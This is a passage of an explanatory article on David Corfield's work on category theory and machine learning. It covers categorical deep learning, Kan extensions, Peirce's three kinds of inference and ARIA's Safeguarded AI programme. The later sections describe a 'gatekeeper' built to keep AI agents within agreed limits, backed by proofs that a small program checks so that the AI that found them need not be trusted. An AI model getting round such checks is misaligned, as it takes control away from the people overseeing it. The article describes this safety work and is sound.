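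When Corfield returned to the thread in February 2024 to say how far the field had come, his evidence was a new preprint. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), who published it as *Position*, want one theory to cover both the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. They start from the equivariant networks that came up in connection with kernels, and show that the equivariance condition, f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every symmetry g, is a special case of a more general condition about monads. The general version also covers operations that aren't symmetries, such as adding an item to the front of a list. For a function f on lists it becomes

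f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

where h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. If r₀ = 0 and r₁ adds its two inputs, f is the sum of the list. If r₁ is a small network with adjustable weights, f is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. It uses the same weights at each step, and in Para this means copying one set of weights and feeding a copy to every step. Similar equations for trees give networks that work on branching structures.

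This is a considerable unification, and it owes more to computer science than to probability theory, on which Corfield had placed most hope. In 2007 a commenter, Creighton Hogg, had asked about type theory, which programmers use to describe structures such as lists and trees. Corfield replied that he knew of no such work in machine learning, but that such work could draw on an enormous literature. However, the networks that *Position* derives already existed, and its main text reports no experiments. Its larger claims are about the future. Gavranović and colleagues hypothesise that networks could learn verifiably correct arguments or code, and hope eventually to specify what kinds of argument a network may use to reach a conclusion.

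In *Learning Is a Kan Extension*, Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2025) came closest to proving Piponi's remark. A Kan extension is a best way to fill in the missing side of a triangle of arrows. They treat a model's predictions as a functor from models to datasets, and show that if this functor has a left adjoint, the adjoint gives a model with the least possible error, for any measure of error that respects the arrows. Smith's example shows how much the last condition matters. The left adjoint sends 2.3 to 3, although 2 is nearer, because there is no arrow from 2.3 to 2. The choice of arrows therefore determines much of what the choice of error measure normally would.

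Their main theorem is that every problem of minimising error can be written as a Kan extension. The proof works by adding arrows that point to the answer. For example, the least-squares line through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) is y = 2.5x − 0.5, which predicts −0.5, 2 and 4.5. The construction adds an arrow from the data (0, 1, 5) to the predictions (−0.5, 2, 4.5), and the Kan extension then selects that line because no other is available. Adding the arrow requires already knowing the line or how to find it. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is unnecessary where an efficient algorithm exists, and suggest that known methods for computing Kan extensions may help where none does. The theorem is correct, but it reformulates the problem and does not make any existing program more accurate.

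Delatre's criticism was therefore too broad, though it applies to much of this work. Other category theorists have raised the issue. Boduroğlu, McNeely and Wittrock (2024) began *Introduction to Categorical Probability*, a guest post at the Café, by asking when it is appropriate "to completely reinvent the wheel". In June 2025 a reader asked which concrete machine learning problems people were solving with categories, and Baez replied that he thought category theory was better for solving abstract ones.

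### Symbolica

In *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, Baez (2024) reported that Symbolica, a company founded by the former Tesla engineer George Morgan, was hiring. The billionaire Vinod Khosla had invested $2 million and then another $30 million. Some category theorists were worried about hype, but Baez was "more worried about what happens if this technology actually works". Gavranović and Lessard, who led research at Symbolica, replied that the company had not begun with category theory. Its first plan was to learn by rewriting hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. They wrote that this had proved unviable and that the company had turned to categorical deep learning about five months earlier.

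Baez calls what followed a "cautionary tale". He says Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists, one of whom was removed from his office, and another resigned. Baez's account is second-hand and gives only one side, since nondisclosure agreements keep those who left from discussing it publicly. It is evidence about the company's management, not about the quality of the mathematics.

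### Causal knowledge and changing data

In his November 2021 post *Causality in Machine Learning*, Corfield returned to an argument he had made at the 2006 Whistler workshop, that when training and test data come from different distributions, background knowledge, much of it causal, must make up for the difference.

Suppose a drug trial in one city shows a rise in the recovery rate of 10 percentage points among younger patients and 30 among older ones. If 80% of the patients are young, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. In a second city, only 30% are young. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the gain there should be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points.

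Now suppose the records show only who wears reading glasses, which older people do more often. The second city has more glasses-wearers, but this time because it offers free eye tests, and its patients are no older than those in the first. Reweighting the results by glasses-wearing would raise the estimate, although the true gain is still 14 points. Deciding whether to reweight requires causal knowledge of why the cities differ, which the figures alone don't provide.

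Paulewicz pointed Corfield to the theory of transportability, which deals with this problem. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set it out in 2011. Corfield had wondered whether his talk "sowed a seed", since some of the audience later brought causal models into machine learning. He recalled that Storkey's was the only other paper at the workshop to raise causality. The lack of citations to Corfield's chapter suggests that the written version had little influence.

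This was the background to his question whether philosophers should interpret finished science or offer suggestions to people still working on it. Baez wanted them to join in, as Aristotle, Descartes and Leibniz had, and named Corfield as an exception to the many philosophers who seemed content to analyse what had already happened. He added that Corfield's frustrations seemed to be an example of the problem.

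By March 2023 Corfield was placing more hope in results than in persuasion. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Category Theory* he feared that the brighter future he imagined might come too late for him. He thought successes in applied category theory, in fields from biology to engineering, might eventually "prove to be unignorable".

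## 2024 to 2026: Corfield's work for the Safeguarded AI programme

In 2021 Corfield wondered whether philosophers should offer ideas to people outside their field, and ARIA later funded him to do so. When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, it planned to use advanced AI to build what its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) called a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

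The plan relied on three mathematical objects. A world model describes the grid and its surroundings, and a specification states what the grid must or must not do. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, Ammann describes one kind of specification that puts an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The third object is a proof that a controller acting in the modelled world meets the specification. A small program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But the proof is about the model, so the guarantee for the real grid depends on how accurate the model is.

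Corfield's project, "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", belongs to TA1.1, the theory part of the programme, where researchers had to define languages for writing these models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's description, which Baez quoted in his February 2025 post, Corfield will explore graded modal logic, type theory and causality with the other teams and develop conceptual tools for the programme. Modal logic adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic, and graded versions attach a quantity to the operator, such as a probability or the amount of a resource used. Type theory describes structures such as lists and also lets a computer reject expressions that make no sense. The description doesn't specify a particular theorem or piece of software, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

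### What people at the Café thought of ARIA

In the comments on that post, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked Corfield what working with ARIA had been like. Leinster was suspicious of the agency because its emails were full of management-speak and it seemed to have military and intelligence links. He thought he had read that it was trying to be a British version of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

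Corfield replied that for him it had mostly meant the "great fun" of discussing ideas with many other people who like to think in terms of category theory. He had seen no reason to be suspicious or to think the programme's goal "less than worthy". He was describing his own experience and did not address the comparison to DARPA. Leinster was right that ARIA resembles DARPA, at least in how it works. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) acknowledges that its fixed terms for directors draw on the American model, and its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, came to know that model at DARPA. This resemblance is not evidence that ARIA's mathematicians do military work.

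Baez was glad that the UK was funding safeguarded AI and "not just AI", and thought good mathematicians would improve its chances. He was still pessimistic because he thought developers cared more about speed than safety. He noted that the UK and the US had just declined to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris.

Baez also posted a response that Julian Rohrhuber had sent to a mailing list for category theorists. Rohrhuber cited the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who had compared his colleagues to nuclear physicists after the Second World War and argued that they could not escape ethical responsibility for their work. Rohrhuber thought the same applied to category theorists, especially when they contribute to AI, because the technology is part of "an arms race of sorts".

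That August, Baez agreed that it was safer for category theorists to work on safeguards than on making AI more powerful, but pointed out that they could also stay out of AI altogether, as he had. He had recently been working on software for modelling epidemics. However, the mathematics behind it had helped to inspire the framework that the programme was now adopting, so choosing a benign application had not kept that mathematics out of AI. Matteo Capucci, who works for the programme, drew a different conclusion from this. He wrote that nobody can rule out harmful uses of mathematics this abstract, so the best that mathematicians can do is encourage good uses and be politically active.

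### Deduction, induction and abduction as triangles

Corfield had mentioned in the February thread that he was finally working on an idea about Charles Peirce, an American philosopher who lived from 1839 to 1914. Corfield (2017) had first posted it on nLab's discussion forum as a "Sunday morning thought". Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference and illustrated them with beans:

- **Deduction.** All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag. Therefore these beans are white.
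- **Induction.** These beans are from this bag, and they are white. Therefore all the beans in the bag are white.
- **Abduction.** These beans are white, and all the beans in this bag are white. Therefore these beans are from the bag.

Corfield's idea was that each kind of inference fills in one side of a triangle of arrows. Let f send each bean to its bag, g each bag to the colour of its beans, and h each bean to its colour. The triangle fits together when h = g ∘ f, meaning that going from bean to bag to colour gives the bean's colour. In deduction, we have f and g and compose them to get h. In induction, we have f and h and look for g, which mathematicians call an extension of h along f. In abduction, we have g and h and look for f, a lift of h through g.

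Composition always has exactly one result, but extensions and lifts may not exist or may not be unique. If a white bean and a black bean came from the same bag, no function g can assign that bag a single colour that matches both. If two bags contain only white beans, a white bean could have come from either.

Corfield (2025), in *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, a set of notes for talks, also considered relations, which may link a thing to several others or to none. With relations there is always a largest extension and a largest lift. Write R(a, b) if bean a came from bag b, S(b, c) if bag b goes with colour c, and T(a, c) if bean a has colour c. The largest extension is

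S(b, c) exactly when, for every bean a, R(a, b) implies T(a, c).

Suppose someone has drawn two white beans from bag 1, a white and a black bean from bag 2, and nothing from bag 3. The extension links bag 1 to white and bag 2 to no colour. It links bag 3 to both white and black, because no bean drawn from bag 3 counts against either.

The largest lift is

R(a, b) exactly when, for every colour c, S(b, c) implies T(a, c).

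Suppose bags 4 and 5 are known to hold only white beans and bag 6 only black ones. The lift links a white bean found on the table to bags 4 and 5, with no preference between them, and not to bag 6.

Using the induction's result as a premise for the abduction makes matters worse. Bag 3 is now linked to both colours, and the white bean isn't black, so the lift rules out bag 3 even though nothing is known about it. Bag 2 is linked to no colour, so the lift would link it to any bean, even a red one.

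*Induction is induction* (Capucci, 2024) takes up Corfield's idea and proposes that the best extension, called a right Kan extension, contains only what the evidence justifies. For relations, though, this is the largest extension, and bag 3 shows that it can include the most where there is least evidence. Capucci noted that his version was far from actual interpolation between data points, but he showed that mathematical induction, which proves a statement for all whole numbers by passing from each number to the next, can be obtained from a Kan extension.

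Corfield's own example with relations uses patients, countries and diseases. Given which countries each patient has visited and which diseases each has caught, one can ask whether everyone who visited a certain country has a certain disease, or whether everyone with that disease visited that country. He suggested that the first might be induction and the second abduction. But both are extensions, with countries and diseases swapped, and Corfield partly conceded this when he wrote that the issue was more about which way the relation pointed. With a lift, one would start from the diseases associated with each country and the diseases each patient has, and work out which countries each patient might have visited.

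### Choosing between possible answers

A reasoner usually wants one good guess, so it needs a way to choose between the possible extensions. Corfield gave the example of nearest-neighbour classification, where a program gives each new item the label of the most similar item in the sample. If a 10 mm bean was white and a 20 mm bean was black, the program labels a 12 mm bean white. In the triangle, the program uses a map k from the whole population to the sample that sends each sampled item to itself, and sets g = h ∘ k.

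The choice depends on a measure of similarity, which the triangle doesn't supply. Corfield compared this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the sample alone can't show which description to extend to the rest. Choosing between them requires background knowledge, a need Corfield had discussed at the machine learning workshop in 2006.

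In abduction, further deductions can narrow the choice of explanation. In September 2017 Corfield added to Peirce's example that all the beans in the bag are known to be large, so one should check whether the white beans are large too. If the beans in bag 4 are large and those in bag 5 are small, one can tell from the size of the bean on the table which of the two bags it came from.

He also recognised that data may not fit any triangle exactly. His notes quote Lawvere, who had anticipated part of the idea by describing both kinds of triangle for random functions and suggesting looking for the arrow that comes nearest to completing them. This search for the nearest arrow is closer to ordinary statistics than requiring an exact fit.

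Venner (2019), in *Thoughts on composition extension lifting*, found the link between extension and induction "quite clear" but the link between lifting and abduction "a lot less clear", and said little about why. One reason is in a passage from Peirce that Corfield put near the start of his notes. Peirce says there that abduction begins from the facts "without, at the outset, having any particular theory in view", but a lift needs a theory at the outset because g must already be given. Peirce also says that induction starts with a hypothesis and then looks for facts, whereas an extension starts with facts. The triangles therefore fit Peirce's bean example better than they fit his account of scientific inquiry.

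Corfield had noticed part of this problem. On his wiki page *deduction, induction, abduction*, he distinguished three cases. A doctor may match symptoms to a known disease, and a detective may choose among the six people who were in the house. In the hardest case, the reasoner doesn't know what type of thing the explanation might be. The first two can be written as lifts, but the third has no middle object to lift to until somebody thinks of one.

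The last part of his 2025 notes, which he called "very sketchy", is about this third case. In the example, someone notices that very high tides come with both a full moon and a new moon, and extends this to a rule that gives the height of the tide for every phase. To explain the rule, they must think of a new object, the relative positions of the earth, moon and sun, with one map to the phases and another to the tides. Corfield could draw the resulting triangle but had no method for finding the new object.

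The triangles may also not separate induction from abduction well in machine learning. Corfield treated classification as an extension and parameter estimation as a lift, but fitting a straight line to data does both, because it extends the data to new inputs by finding a slope and an intercept. The notes, which he described as work in progress, give a common vocabulary for these tasks.

### Wiring systems together

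By the time of his Prague lecture in February 2026, Corfield was describing the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) as the centre of the programme's approach. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) had set out this framework for open systems, which can interact with other systems through interfaces. An operad is a collection of operations, each with several inputs and one output, that can be plugged into one another. Wiring several systems into one is such an operation.

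The "double" refers to double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. In DOTS, loose arrows connect systems and tight arrows compare their behaviour. For example, a map into a system from a clock that ticks 0, 1, 2 and so on picks out one run of the system. A map out of a system can provide a guarantee. If it labels every state "safe" or "unsafe", and no step changes the label, a system that starts in a safe state will stay safe. The definitions are very abstract, and in *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories* (September 2025) Corfield asked other category theorists to help him make sense of the central one.

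His lecture gave an example of each of two styles of wiring, undirected and directed. The undirected example was a model of an epidemic with susceptible, infected and recovered people. One part of the model covers infection and the other covers recovery. They fit together because they share the number of infected people, and the wiring is undirected because neither part sends that number to the other. The directed example used two machines that each record whether they have received an odd or an even number of 1s. Wiring outputs to inputs can turn them into a machine that counts to four and starts again, provided the second machine receives a 1 only when another 1 arrives while the first is showing "odd".

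In his April talk *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*, Corfield (2026) asked what the difference implies about causation. A directed wire looks like a cause leading to an effect, whereas a shared variable does not. He quoted Bertrand Russell, who in 1913 called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He also quoted Filippo Bonchi, Paweł Sobociński and Fabio Zanasi, researchers with projects in the programme, who had found it useful to discard causality when studying linear dynamical systems. But he noted that most philosophers keep the idea of causation, and that law, medicine, biology and everyday speech use it widely. He left the question open for physics.

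The epidemic example suggests that the wiring alone doesn't determine whether a model includes causes. Its two parts share a variable without direction, but infected people still cause new infections within the first part. A modeller can therefore leave direction out of the connections without denying that the systems contain causes.

The choice of formalism also affects how a model represents time. Corfield quoted Myers's observation that the version of DOTS in the 2025 paper works well when the whole system has a single clock. A related formalism suits systems whose parts have their own clocks, but the modeller must then also specify how those clocks combine.

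### A system's model of its surroundings

In the April talk, Corfield also discussed the idea that a system needs a model of the relevant features of its environment to function well. He used the fact that the system and its environment have dual interfaces, meaning that each one's outputs are the other's inputs. If A is the set of things the system can sense and B is the set of things it can do, then at any moment the environment amounts to a function from B to A, which gives the response to each possible action.

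He distinguished three kinds of environment, which a thermostat can illustrate. In the simplest, the function never changes, so turning the heating on always produces the same temperature. In the second, it changes by itself, as when the same heating has less effect in winter. In the third, it depends on what the system has done before, because a room that has been heated for an hour is still warm. A thermostat that models only the first kind will do badly in a real room. Similarly, the proofs behind the programme's guarantees may not hold in the world if they are based on the wrong kind of world model.

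The month before, in *Categorical systems theory*, Corfield (2026) had approached control through Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Some variants show that a system stays stable under outside disturbances, and others show that a controller can choose inputs that make it stable. Corfield thought existing categorical work on ordinary Lyapunov functions should extend to these variants.

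### Emergence

Both talks also dealt with emergence, where a whole behaves in a way that combining the behaviour of its parts would not give. This matters for safety because a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, one component might be able to go from state a to state b and from state c to an unsafe state d, while another can go from b to c. Neither can get from a to d alone, but together they can go from a to b to c to d.

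In April, Corfield put the question in terms of the two directions of a double category. One can connect the parts and then coarse-grain the result, which means treating different states as the same, or coarse-grain the parts and then connect them. Emergence appears as a difference between the two results. For example, suppose one train line runs from Ashby to the north station of a city, and another runs from the south station to Beeston. Connecting the lines gives no route from Ashby to Beeston by train alone. But if a map shows each line as stopping in "the city", connecting them on the map shows a route that doesn't exist.

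Coarse-graining can also make a system easier to understand and control, as in Erik Hoel's work on causal emergence, which Corfield cited. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, while state 4 always leads to itself. No state is sufficient to bring about state 1. If 1, 2 and 3 are merged, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, so each is both necessary and sufficient for its effect.

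These examples show a weaker kind of emergence than the classical one. Corfield quoted C. D. Broad, who in 1925 defined an emergent property as one that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. In the examples here, anyone who knows the parts and how they connect can calculate the mismatch, which is why it is useful to an engineer.

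### The programme changes course

In November 2025 Baez reported on Azimuth that most of the theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. The project would concentrate on software for programming with category theory, on DOTS, and on example applications. Baez based this on conversations with people involved and apologised for any errors.

Eight days later, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would not fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. Fewer teams now focused on the theory, but the tools' purpose widened to include verifying software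 and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its security.

The programme's ambitions for AI safety changed too. Ammann wrote that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She had replaced Dalrymple as director by the end of April 2026. He had led the programme for almost three years and stayed on as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the handover did not change the contracts, funding or objectives of the researchers working on the tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

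Baez had also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were supposed to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026. There is no public sign that it appeared on time. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages as the "intended output", though the agency may not have updated the page. Nachmany (2026) introduced the subject in an August seminar at the Topos Institute, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, and still gave the 2025 paper as the reference.

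That August, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list showed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. In September, the month Corfield started in Prague, the list marked his project as active. An active grant doesn't show whether a project is still part of the main effort, and Baez did not name Corfield among the people writing the thesis. Corfield's talks in 2026 were nevertheless mostly about DOTS and the questions it raises.
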